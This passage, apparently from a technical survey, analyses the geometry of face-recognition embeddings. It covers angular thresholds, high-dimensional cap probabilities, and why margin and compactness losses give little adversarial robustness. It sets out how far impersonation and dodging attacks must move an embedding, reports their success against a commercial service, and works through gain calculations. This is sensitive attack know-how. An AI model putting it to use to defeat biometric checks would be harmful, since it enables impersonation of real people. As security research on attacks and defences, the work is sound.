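ArcFace's margin of 0.5 radians is 28.6°. On the arc, θ₂ = 72° − θ₁, so the boundary is where θ₁ + 28.6° = 72° − θ₁. The SphereFace row shows a stricter margin than SphereFace achieves in practice. Its training needs plain softmax mixed into the loss, and Deng and colleagues found that the combined loss behaves roughly as if m were 1.5. That would put the boundary at 28.8° and shrink the gap to 14.4°.

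These distances apply only to an embedding that moves directly toward w₂. If it moves away from w₁ at right angles to that direction, then cos θ₂ = cos θ₁ cos 72°, and the ArcFace boundary is 50° away instead of 21.7°. In 512 dimensions, almost any direction chosen without regard to w₂ is nearly perpendicular to it. Training photographs can therefore satisfy the margin even though, in Deng and colleagues' measurements, they typically end up 35° to 40° from their class vector. Ordinary differences in lighting or pose mostly move an embedding in directions where the boundary is far away, but an attacker can choose the direction in which it is close.

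### What happens to the margin after training

Wang and colleagues argued that the gap between CosFace's two boundaries is a safety zone. On a graph with cos θ₁ and cos θ₂ as its axes, the boundaries are parallel lines √2·m apart, or 0.49 for m = 0.35. They concluded that a small perturbation near the boundary is less likely to cause an error than with normalised softmax, which has no gap.

The argument covers movements of the embedding, but not how far a small change to the pixels moves it. It also assumes that the gap is still there when the system is in use. Training applies the margin to the training photographs. If a photograph's embedding falls in the gap, the loss is high, and training moves the embedding out. *SphereFace Revived*, by Liu and colleagues, says that the stricter criterion produces a margin between embeddings if the network learns to satisfy it on the training samples.

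The rule in use is much simpler. With a match threshold τ, the system accepts photograph a as the person in photograph b when

f(a) · f(b) ≥ τ

The decision rule used after training has no margin m, no class vector and no competing identity. The margin now has an effect only through the network's weights, which determine where natural photographs are embedded. If an altered photograph lands in what was the gap between identities during training, no loss moves it out, and the system compares its score with the threshold as it would for any other photograph.

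### The cap around a template

On the sphere, the embeddings that satisfy the rule form a cap around the template with an angular radius of α = arccos τ. Researchers often publish the threshold as a squared distance δ instead, and the conversion is

cos α = 1 − δ/2

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, lists the thresholds at which 15 networks were most accurate on LFW. For an ArcFace network the threshold was 1.445, so cos α = 0.2775 and α = 73.9°. The table converts the thresholds of the five networks with the same architecture but different losses. AM-Softmax has the same formula as CosFace.

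| Training loss | LFW accuracy | Threshold (squared distance) | Cosine | Radius of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 1.083 | 0.459 | 62.7° |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 1.277 | 0.362 | 68.8° |
| Softmax | 99.6% | 1.315 | 0.343 | 70.0° |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 1.445 | 0.278 | 73.9° |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 1.552 | 0.224 | 77.1° |

Across all 15 networks the radius runs from 63° to 81°. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) gives typical thresholds as no more than 70°, but the thresholds used in its own tests correspond to 76° to 80°. The best threshold also depends on the photographs. For one of the paper's ArcFace networks it was 75.9° on LFW, 77.9° on pairs of frontal and profile photographs, and 79.4° on AgeDB, where the photographs of a person can be decades apart. Pose and ageing increase the angle between two photographs of the same person,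 so the most accurate cap is wider. These thresholds all balance the two kinds of error on a small benchmark. An operator who needs a false match rate of one in a million will often have to choose a narrower cap.

Schroff and colleagues used a threshold of 1.242 for FaceNet on LFW. If that is a squared distance, as their definitions imply, it converts to a cap radius of 67.7°. If it is a plain distance, as one passage of their paper suggests, the radius is 76.8°.

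These caps are wide enough to overlap. If two templates are at right angles, the embedding halfway between them is 45° from each, well inside both 70° caps. A verification system would accept a photograph with that embedding as either person, whereas a trained classifier would have to choose between them.

### How little of the sphere the cap covers

A 70° cap centred on the North Pole would reach down to 20° north and cover 33% of the globe's surface, but in 512 dimensions a cap of the same angle covers almost none of the sphere's surface.

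The points at an angle θ from the template form a ring of radius sin θ. On a globe the ring is a circle of latitude, and its size is proportional to sin θ. In d dimensions, its size is proportional to sin θ raised to the power d − 2. The chance that a uniformly random direction falls in a cap of radius α is therefore

P(α) = ∫₀^α sin^(d−2) θ dθ / ∫₀^π sin^(d−2) θ dθ

With d = 512 the power is 510. The sine of 70° is 0.940, and 0.940 multiplied by itself 510 times is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the ring at 70° is that much smaller than the ring at 90°. Evaluating the integrals gives

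P(70°) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶

or slightly less than one in a million billion. A search among 50 billion random templates would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of producing even one false match.

The chance that a random direction falls inside the cap is extremely sensitive to the cap's radius and the number of dimensions. It is 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 74°, 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 78° and 4 × 10⁻⁵ at 80°. For the five caps in the table above, it ranges from 2 × 10⁻²⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, although the networks have almost the same accuracy on LFW. With embeddings of 128 numbers, a 70° cap would contain about one random direction in 27,000.

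### How close a stranger is to the edge

In high dimensions, nearly all random directions lie close to 90° from the template. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the exact distribution of angles between random vectors. *Random Point Sets on the Sphere* (2015) shows that, for large d, the angle is within √(c log d / d) radians of 90° with high probability, where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. The spread therefore narrows as d grows.

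Kim, Paik and colleagues show that the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 1/√512, or 0.044, which corresponds to an angle 2.5° from a right angle. About 95% of random directions lie between 85° and 95° from the fixed one. To fall inside a 70° cap by chance, an embedding would need a squared cosine of at least 0.117, which is 60 times the average.

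A typical stranger is therefore about 90° from the template, only 20° beyond the edge of the cap at 70°. The gap is 16° with ArcFace's 73.9° and 13° with CosFace's 77.1°.

Let t be the template and u the embedding of a stranger at right angles to it, both of length one. To move u to 70° from t, the attacker has to add only 0.364t, a little over a third of the template, and scale the result back to length one. The straight-line distance to the template falls from 1.41 to 1.15, or by about a fifth.

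The direction of the movement matters far more than its length. Moving the stranger's embedding 20° in a random direction would typically change its angle to the template by less than 1°, whereas moving it 20° towards the template would bring it to the cap. A random movement hardly ever points at the cap, but an attacker can use the gradient to find changes to the photograph that move the embedding towards it. The number of pixels that must change to cover 20° depends on the network between the photograph and the embedding.

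### Where real faces lie

Embeddings of real faces are not uniformly random, although their average distances make them look that way. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured these distances on LFW for several networks. For four networks trained with ArcFace, AdaFace or SphereFace-R, the average cosine between different people was between 0.004 and 0.007, an angle of 89.6° to 89.8°. For FaceNet, the angle was about 87°.

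The average angle can be near 90° even if people who resemble each other are closer than that and others are further apart. Leroy and colleagues looked for such structure in photographs of 1,965 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "male", "smiling" or "eyeglasses". For each label, they took one photograph per person and compared the distances between people with the same label to the distances between people with different labels. If the label had no influence on the embeddings, both sets of distances would have the same distribution. A statistical test rejected equal distributions for a large majority of the labels. Men and women formed clearly separate groups in both FaceNet and ArcFace. In all five networks they tested, labels that vary less among one person's photographs tended to have more influence, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.66.

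No training loss requires this arrangement, but it has a large effect on false matches. As a simple model, suppose each embedding in a group has a cosine of 0.4 with a common group direction and is otherwise random. Two members of the group then have an average cosine of 0.4² = 0.16, which puts them 81° apart instead of 90°. The chance that one falls in another's 70° cap rises from 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of more than 400 million. Even a modest resemblance within a group therefore makes the uniform calculation useless for predicting error rates.

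Measured error rates confirm that real face embeddings are not uniformly random. Kim, Paik and colleagues report that the ArcFace network mentioned above accepted 0.87% of the pairs of different people on AgeDB, apparently at its best threshold of 79.4°. With uniformly random embeddings, the same threshold would accept 0.0015% of such pairs, nearly 600 times fewer.

These departures from uniformity help an attacker a little, because someone who already resembles the target starts less than 90° away. But even a stranger at exactly 90° is only 20° from the cap.

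### What a benchmark counts

The false match rate and the accuracy on LFW both come from counting errors over a fixed set of photograph pairs. Every photograph in these sets was taken for reasons unrelated to the network, such as to cover a news event or support a visa application. The count therefore estimates how often the network errs on naturally occurring photographs.

The attacker needs only one perturbation within the budget that carries the embedding across the threshold, however unlikely it would be to arise in a camera. Such a perturbation could exist for every photograph in the benchmark even if the false match rate were exactly zero. The false match rate is an average over natural photographs, while the attacker's success depends on the worst case close to each of them.

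A larger benchmark doesn't close this gap. Each split of Schroff and colleagues' main test compared 100,000 photographs with another 100,000, for a total of ten billion pairs. An event with a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per pair would almost certainly not appear among them, but an attacker can construct it with gradient descent.

The same goes for the ideal that Liu and colleagues set for SphereFace, that the largest distance within any person's photographs should be smaller than the smallest distance between two people. If a network achieved this on every natural photograph, one threshold would separate them all perfectly, but the ideal would not cover altered photographs. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the 15 ordinarily trained networks scored between 98.2% and 99.7% on LFW, and an iterative gradient attack could fool each of them with a median change of less than 2 colour steps out of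 255.

### Moving the threshold

An operator worried about impersonation can narrow the cap. This moves its edge away from strangers' embeddings, but also closer to those of the enrolled person's own photographs.

Let g be the angle between an enrolled person's new photograph and their template. To dodge, that person has to move the embedding outwards by α − g. To impersonate them, a typical stranger has to move inwards by 90° − α. The two distances add up to

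(α − g) + (90° − α) = 90° − g

The threshold cancels out. It divides a fixed total between the two kinds of attack and cannot increase both distances.

For one of the ArcFace networks that Leroy and colleagues measured, two photographs of the same person had an average cosine of 0.71, so g is about 45°. With a 74° cap, dodging takes 29° and impersonation 16°. With a 65° cap, dodging takes 20° and impersonation 25°. The average overstates the protection against dodging for some photographs, because an old or badly lit one may already be at 68°. The 74° cap accepts that photograph with 6° to spare, and the 65° cap rejects it without any attack.

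At the thresholds that suit LFW, this geometry means an embedding has to move less far for impersonation than for dodging. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' white-box results, in which impersonation needed a smaller perturbation than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks. They still describe impersonation as the harder attack overall, possibly because in black-box attacks the attacker cannot compute the direction of the target's cap exactly.

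Their five networks with the same architecture also show part of the trade-off. Under the l-infinity norm, the perturbation needed for dodging increases with the radius of the cap, from AM-Softmax at 62.7° to CosFace at 77.1°. Under the l2 norm the order is nearly the same, but two neighbouring networks swap places or tie under some attacks. Impersonation doesn't follow the reverse order. The AM-Softmax network has the narrowest cap but was the easiest to impersonate someone on, probably because changing the loss also changes where the embeddings lie and how strongly they respond to the pixels.

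A cleaner comparison keeps the network fixed and changes only the threshold. Kim, Paik and colleagues did this with Amazon's commercial face comparison service, using artificial faces that look like someone else but match a target. In one set of tests, 93.87% of the attacks succeeded at the default threshold of 0.8 on the service's confidence scale, and 13.70% succeeded at 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement. They warn that raising a trained network's threshold causes many more false rejections, which makes it an unattractive defence for most uses.

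To gain room against both attacks at once, a designer would have to reduce g by bringing the embeddings of each person's photographs closer together. Reducing g from 45° to 35° would add 10° to the total room, provided strangers stayed at 90° and each degree remained as hard to cross.

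## The view that tight, well-separated groups resist attack

If a network places embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart, an attacker has to move an embedding further to change the answer. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups built defences on this idea and reported large gains. Nearly all of their evidence comes from image classifiers, not face networks. This section gives their original figures, which predate stronger tests such as those in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023).

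### The argument and its premise

Suppose a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. Every embedding lies within a distance r of its own centre, and any two centres are at least R apart. The boundary between two classes is then at least R/2 from either centre, so an attack has to move the embedding by at least R/2 − r. Let K be the largest ratio of change in the embedding to change in the pixels (the Lipschitz constant). A perturbation δ moves the embedding by at most K‖δ‖, so a successful attack needs

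‖δ‖ ≥ (R/2 − r) / K

Tighter classes lower r, and better separation raises R. The argument assumes that K does not rise, in which case either one forces the attacker to make a larger change to the pixels.

In a face system, the angle to the edge of the cap takes the place of R/2 − r. In the earlier example of a 74° cap, if a new network brings an enrolled person's photographs 10° closer to the template, the distance for dodging rises from 29° to 39°, about a third. But if that network also moves embeddings a third further for the same change in pixels, dodging is as easy as before.

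Photographs of one person usually differ by far more than 8 colour steps, because of lighting, pose and expression. A network that places them all near one point has learned to ignore these large changes. This gives some support to the premise, since the network might ignore small changes as well. However, an attacker's perturbation doesn't resemble a change of lighting or pose, so the training photographs do little to teach the network to ignore it.

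Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019), in *MadNet*, made the premise explicit. They define the embedding margin η as the smallest distance between the embeddings of two images from different classes. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. For small perturbations, they derive the approximate bound

‖δ‖ ≥ η / ‖J‖

and conclude that enlarging the margin is meaningless unless something limits the Jacobian. The bound is a little optimistic, since it assumes that the attacker must travel all the way to another class's embeddings. Reaching the boundary is enough, and that may be only half as far.

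They also found some direct evidence that distance matters. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and attacked it with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The attack often made the classifier label trucks as automobiles and dogs as cats, in each case choosing the nearest class in the embedding space. This comparison was made within a single network, whose sensitivity to pixel changes is roughly fixed, so it doesn't show whether retraining the network to separate its classes would change that sensitivity.

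Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the idea a general principle and predicted that losses such as the centre loss would improve robustness as well as accuracy. One of his examples shows why the premise is needed. He counted defensive distillation, a training method that multiplies the inputs to the softmax by a factor T, as increasing the separation between classes. But multiplying every output by T also multiplies K by T, so the required change in pixels stays the same. Carlini and Wagner, whose analysis he used, had already concluded in 2016 that the method did not resist attack.

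### Robustness during neural collapse

The evidence from Papyan and colleagues is unusual because they tested ordinary softmax classifiers, with nothing added to the loss, as neural collapse progressed. For each of 21 combinations of network and dataset, they attacked 100 test images with DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest estimated boundary until the predicted class changes. They divided the l2 norm of each perturbation by that of the image.

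Between the first epoch (pass through the training data) with zero training error and the last, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. Most of the total improvement came in this late phase. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the typical one, which gained about 2.5% of the image's length.

Papyan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the improvement. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure the stretching. If they are very unequal, a little noise in a strongly stretched direction can outweigh the signal. When the class means form a simplex, the nonzero singular values of their matrix are all equal, so the last layer does not amplify noise in some directions more than in others.

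They also proved that the simplex is the best arrangement against random noise in the embedding. Suppose the class means have length at most one and each number in the embedding has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As σ goes to zero, the lowest achievable error rate falls roughly as

exp(−β/σ²), with β = C / (4(C − 1))

where C is the number of classes, and only a simplex achieves it.

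Both results concern the last layer. They take the noise in the embedding as given, but the attacker's advantage comes from the many layers that turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the embedding. The DeepFool measurements cover the whole network, but they show only that collapse and robustness increased during the same epochs, when training was changing every layer. DeepFool also does not necessarily find the smallest perturbation that works, so part of the rise in measured robustness could be due to the attack becoming less efficient.

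### Gaussian groups, and spotting attacks

In 2018, Wan, Zhong and colleagues, in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, proposed a loss that shapes each class into a Gaussian cloud. In its simplest form, with z the embedding, μ_k the learned mean of class k and d_k = ½‖z − μ_k‖², the loss for an image of class y is

L = −log [ exp(−(1 + a)d_y) / (exp(−(1 + a)d_y) + Σ_(k≠y) exp(−d_k)) ] + λd_y

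The number a sets a margin by inflating the computed distance to the image's own class. The last term pulls the embedding towards its class mean and equals the centre loss up to a constant.

The Gaussian mixture loss is the only defence in the group whose developers also trained a face network. The network reached 99.20% on LFW, compared with 98.56% for softmax and 99.05% for softmax with the centre loss, all trained on CASIA-WebFace. Wan and colleagues reported no attacks on the face network, only on classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits, using the one-step FGSM. With a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate was 23.6% for the Gaussian mixture loss, 24.1% for softmax and 43.1% for softmax with the centre loss. At 0.3, all three were between 81% and 86%, and Wan and colleagues concluded that all three seemed vulnerable. The centre loss result also counts against Smith's prediction,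 at least at the smaller budget.

Their main claim was that if natural images fall in tight clouds, an embedding far from every cloud is suspicious, even if the classifier is confident. They tested this by using the distance to the nearest mean to separate natural digits from attacked ones. At the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, the error rate was 37.7% for softmax, 10.2% for the centre loss and 3.1% for the Gaussian mixture loss. When they used an attack that aimed for the centre of another class, the error rate for the Gaussian mixture loss rose only to 4.3%, but that attack still took a single step, so it was a mild test. A face system already makes a similar check by rejecting any embedding outside the cap, and an impersonation attack aims for the inside of the cap from the start.

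Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim in the later version, *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*. They changed the second term so that, under some approximations, the best solution places all class means the same distance apart, and argued that this symmetry makes the classifier itself robust. They supported this by citing earlier defences with similar geometry. However, this arrangement is again a simplex, so the result cannot hold exactly for a face network with thousands of people.

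### Separating the hidden layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the closeness of different classes in the embedding space as the main reason that adversarial examples exist. Their loss gives each class k a learned centre c_k. To the usual softmax loss it adds, for an image of class y,

‖z − c_y‖ − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_(k≠y) ( ‖z − c_k‖ + ‖c_y − c_k‖ )

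The first distance pulls the embedding towards its own centre. The other two push it away from the remaining centres and push the centres away from one another. Mustafa and colleagues applied this loss to several layers inside the network as well as to the last one.

They supported it with a proposition. The embeddings an attacker can reach from an image within the budget form a region, and ρ is the largest distance from the centre of that region to its edge. If images of different classes are always more than 2ρ apart, no attack within the budget can succeed. This is the argument above with its premise implicit in ρ, which grows with the network's sensitivity. The loss rewards larger distances between classes but has no term that keeps ρ small.

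Even so, the reported gains were large. On CIFAR-10, under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03 (nearly 8 colour steps), a softmax network's accuracy fell from 90.80% to 0.01%, while accuracy with the new loss fell from 90.45% to 27.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy with the new loss fell to 25.9%. An adaptive attack on the full training loss lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly further, to 27.09%.

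Accuracy under PGD depended heavily on which layers the loss was applied to. It was 13.56% with the loss on the last hidden layer alone, 20.70% with the preceding layer added, and 27.23% with a third. The losses that train face networks normally act only on the final embedding, so even at face value the experiment supports a smaller benefit for them.

Separation alone was also less effective than adversarial training. Against attacks with a budget of 0.02, Mustafa and colleagues reported accuracy of 39.3% for their loss alone, 48.5% for the standard form of adversarial training, and 58.5% for the two combined. The combined network also had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 91.9%, even though adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy.

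### Fixed centres and denser classes

Earlier theoretical work had shown that learning to resist attacks can take far more training images than learning to classify. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) could not add images, so in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* they proposed packing the embeddings of the existing ones more densely. Each embedding would then have enough neighbours of its own class for the network to learn reliable answers around it.

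They define sample density as the number of training embeddings in a small region divided by the region's volume. Softmax keeps it low, they argue, because an image can always reduce its loss by moving further from the boundary, so the embeddings spread out. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss drops the softmax during training:

L = ½ ‖z − μ*_y‖²

The centres μ*_k all have the same length, and the researchers fix them before training so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Since the centres cannot move, the embeddings and centres cannot all shrink to zero, as they can with the centre loss alone. The density around an embedding of class k is then proportional to

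N_k · p_k(L) / L^((d−1)/2)

where N_k is the number of images in the class, p_k(L) is the share of them with a loss near L, and d is the dimension. For softmax, the corresponding formula counts only the images of class k that share the same closest rival. In CASIA-WebFace, with about 494,000 photographs, the average is 47 per person but only 0.004 per ordered pair of people. By this reasoning, face networks should benefit more than most.

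But density in the embedding space can increase without any new training images. In 512 dimensions, halving every loss would multiply the volume term by about 10⁷⁷. The training images would still be as far apart in pixel space as before, with no new examples in the gaps between them. The benefit for robustness again depends on how the network responds to small changes in the pixels.

Pang and colleagues tested the idea more carefully than most, using the MMC loss itself as the objective of their PGD attack on MMC networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255.

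| Training loss | Unaltered images | 10 steps of PGD | 50 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Softmax + centre | 92.8% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Gaussian mixture | 92.5% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
| MMC, centres placed at random | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| MMC, centres spread as far as possible | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
| MMC, adversarial training | 81.8% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

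The centre loss gave almost no protection. The Gaussian mixture loss looked useful after 10 attack steps but had lost nearly all of its advantage after 50, which shows how much a reported gain can depend on the number of steps. The MMC loss kept most of its gain with random centres, so on this evidence tight classes mattered more than maximal separation. With adversarial training, the MMC loss added only about one point under the same attack.

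A defence can also look strong because it makes the gradient useless to the attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. To check for this, Pang and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. Accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as they raised the number of samples behind each estimate from 128 to 8,192. They took this fall towards the accuracy measured under PGD as a sign that the robustness was real. On CIFAR-100, the MMC loss raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 8.0% to 23.4%.

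### Limiting the sensitivity as well

Rozenberg and colleagues concluded from their bound that a defence should raise the margin and lower the Jacobian together. Training compares images in pairs, and their loss adds three terms to softmax:

- The squared difference between the cosine of the two embeddings and its target, which is 1 for the same class and 0 for different classes.
- The average distance of the embeddings from their class mean.
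- The norm of the Jacobian, with a weight of 0.01 to bring it to about the same size as the other terms.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.02 and ten steps of PGD, Rozenberg and colleagues reported that MadNet reached 55.2% accuracy without adversarial training and 60.2% with it. Mustafa and colleagues had reported 39.3% and 58.5% for their method. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.01, MadNet did worse than that method without adversarial training (33.5% against 38.9%) and much better with it (63.1% against 44.0%). Rozenberg and colleagues counted only images the network had classified correctly before the attack, so their figures are somewhat higher than ordinary accuracies.

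MadNet fits the compactness argument better than the other defences because it includes a Jacobian term, which limits the embedding's sensitivity to changes in the image, and the argument assumes that this sensitivity is low. Because of that term, MadNet's results can't show that compactness alone is enough. The researchers measured how much each term contributed to the clustering of the embeddings, but that doesn't show how much of the robustness came from the Jacobian term. The term also controls sensitivity only at the training images, and an attack moves some distance away from them.

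The "local compactness" term in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (2020) penalises ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖, the distance between one layer's representations of an image and its attacked copy. Training therefore acts more directly on the quantity the premise is about, but it requires attacked images, so it is a form of adversarial training.

### Prototypes combined with adversarial training

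Current work in this line makes a more modest claim. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, give each class a prototype, a learned vector that serves as both its centre and its class vector. Their method, Adv-DPNP, trains on each image x and an attacked copy x̃. For each of the two, the loss contains

−log p_y + (λ/2) ‖f − c_y‖²

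where f is the embedding, c_y the prototype of the correct class and p_y the probability the network gives that class. Another term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, and a last one penalises differences between the network's predictions for x and x̃. The attacked copies adjust the network's weights but are not allowed to move the prototypes, so the natural images determine where the classes lie.

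The last two columns of the CIFAR-10 results give the scatter ratio, which is directly relevant to the compactness argument. It is the inverse of Fisher's ratio, so a lower number means tighter, better-separated classes. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks, used here with a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images.

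| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Scatter ratio, unaltered | Scatter ratio, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.0% | 0.029 | 0.597 |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| Adversarial training with an angular margin | 80.28% | 47.29% | 0.139 | 0.271 |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 0.059 | 0.084 |

The ordinary network has the tightest classes on unaltered images but no resistance to AutoAttack. Under attack, its ratio becomes about 20 times worse, while Adv-DPNP's worsens by less than half. Tight groups of unaltered images are therefore not enough to make a network resistant. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues claim only that good geometry helps a network that already trains on attacked images, and that the groups should stay tight when the images are attacked.

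Even this benefit is mostly in accuracy on unaltered images, where Adv-DPNP beats TRADES by 3.25 points, compared with only 0.18 points under AutoAttack. TRADES resists AutoAttack slightly better than plain adversarial training, although its classes are looser on both unaltered and attacked images. The version with an angular margin is the closest of the five to the losses used for faces. It was the weakest of the four defended networks on CIFAR-10 but the strongest on CIFAR-100, where it scored 25.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.39% for Adv-DPNP.

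## The view that the losses place the embeddings but leave the network free between them

The argument that tight groups resist attack assumes that a network does not become more sensitive to small pixel changes as training pulls the groups together. The training losses do not guarantee this, because they depend on where the network places the training photographs, not on how much the embedding changes when someone alters one slightly. A very sensitive network can therefore have a very low loss.

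Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) explain in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the pixels into an arbitrarily large movement of the embedding. They discuss classifiers that compare an embedding with stored examples, which is close to what a face system does.

### What the loss does not measure

For fixed class vectors, the usual face losses are functions of the embeddings of the training photographs x₁, …, x_N and of nothing else:

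L = ℓ( f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x_N) )

If a function h is zero at all N photographs, adding it to f and scaling the result back to length one leaves the loss unchanged, whatever h does elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that a photograph had a single colour value x, and every training photograph had an even value. The function h(x) = a·sin(πx/2) is zero at every even number and either a or −a at every odd number. Adding h therefore shifts the network's unscaled output by a or −a one colour step from a training photograph, and the loss puts no limit on a.

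A real network cannot represent every such function, and training finds some functions more easily than others. But the loss does not make a face network smooth, so any smoothness it has must come from its architecture, the training method or the variety of the photographs.

The training photographs vary in far fewer ways than an attacker can change an image. CASIA-WebFace has about 47 photographs per person, and the differences among 47 photographs span at most 46 directions in a pixel space of 37,632 dimensions. Photographs of other people add few new directions for their number, because light and pose change all faces in similar ways.

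### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

For a 112 by 112 colour photograph x and an embedding of 512 numbers, the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of rates of change in MadNet's bound, has 512 rows and 37,632 columns. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

so the embedding moves by about ‖J(x)δ‖. Dividing this by ‖δ‖ gives the gain, the distance the embedding moves per unit of pixel change. The gain depends on the direction of δ. Its highest value over all directions is the largest singular value of J(x), written σ₁, which is also the network's local Lipschitz constant at x. The Lipschitz constant K of the whole network is the largest gain between any two photographs.

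Khan and colleagues prove a local version of the earlier bound on the size of a successful attack, which needs the Lipschitz constant K only near the photograph. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the equivalent bound for an ordinary classifier, using the gap between the two highest scores instead of the distance to the boundary.

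Computing K exactly is intractable for a deep network, so researchers estimate the local constant at sample images. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) did this for a network that detects hidden watermarks and found an average of 1,079 over 100 photographs. The classical transforms that the network replaces preserve distances, so their constant is exactly 1. The network's average depends on how it scales its inputs and outputs, so the number can't be applied to face embeddings, but it shows how sensitive a network can become when nothing in training limits its gain.

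Random noise is a poor test of this sensitivity. J has at most 512 nonzero singular values, while a random perturbation spreads its length over all 37,632 directions. Its root-mean-square effect on the embedding is

√( (σ₁² + … + σ₅₁₂²) / 37,632 ) · ‖δ‖ ≤ √(512 / 37,632) · σ₁‖δ‖ ≈ 0.12 σ₁‖δ‖

To first order, random noise therefore typically moves the embedding less than an eighth as far as the most effective perturbation of the same length. The difference is greater if a few singular values are much larger than the rest. A face network can thus be robust to grain in a photograph and still be easy to attack.

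### Small differences between people, large differences in light

Any pair of photographs gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant:

K ≥ ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖

Training pushes the embeddings of two different people far apart, but the pixel distance between their photographs is fixed. If the photographs are nearly the same in pixels, the network must have a high gain somewhere, and the closest such pair sets the strictest lower bound on that gain.

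Aligned photographs of different people can be close in their raw grey levels. Adini, Moses and Ullman photographed 25 men without glasses or beards for *Face Recognition: The Problem of Compensating for Changes in Illumination Direction* (1997). They lined up each man's eyes and nose with fixed marks before taking the picture, and lit him from the left and then from the right. For every man, moving the light changed the grey levels more than replacing him with any of the other 24.

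They then tried 107 ways of processing the pictures, including edge maps and filters tuned to stripes of a given width and direction. The best still failed on 5 of the 25 faces. People identified the same faces under new conditions with more than 97% accuracy. A filter that helped with one kind of change could hurt with another. Raw grey levels produced no errors on smiling faces, for example, but a filter sensitive to horizontal features failed on 34% of them.

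A face network therefore has to suppress some large differences in the pixels and amplify some small ones. A loss on intra-class and inter-class variance rewards this. It also pushes K up, since a network with a low gain in every direction could not separate people who look alike, but how far it pushes K up is a quantitative question.

### A gain calculation

The face benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives the size of a typical successful attack. For their ArcFace network with a 73.9° cap, the smallest impersonating perturbation they found had a median size of 0.62 colour steps per colour value (root mean square). The l2 norm over the whole photograph is

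0.62 × √37,632 = 0.62 × 194 ≈ 120

A typical stranger starts at 90° from the template and has to reach 73.9°, a movement of 16.1°. The straight-line distance between two embeddings at an angle φ is 2 sin(φ/2), which here is 0.28. The gain is

0.28 / 120 ≈ 0.0023

The table compares this with two ordinary pairs of photographs. Their pixel differences are assumed round numbers, chosen to agree with the finding that lighting can change pixels more than identity does. The 45° angle for the same person is the average that Leroy and colleagues measured on another ArcFace network, and 90° is typical for two different people.

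| Change | Root-mean-square colour change | l2 norm | Angle moved | Distance moved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different light | 50 (assumed) | 9,700 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.00008 |
| Two people, same light | 25 (assumed) | 4,850 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.00029 |
| Impersonation attack | 0.62 | 120 | 16° | 0.28 | 0.0023 |

Per unit of pixel change, the attack moves the embedding about 30 times as far as a change in lighting does, and 8 times as far as a change of person. The gain of 0.0023 is an average over the attack's path, so the local Lipschitz constant must be at least that high somewhere along it.

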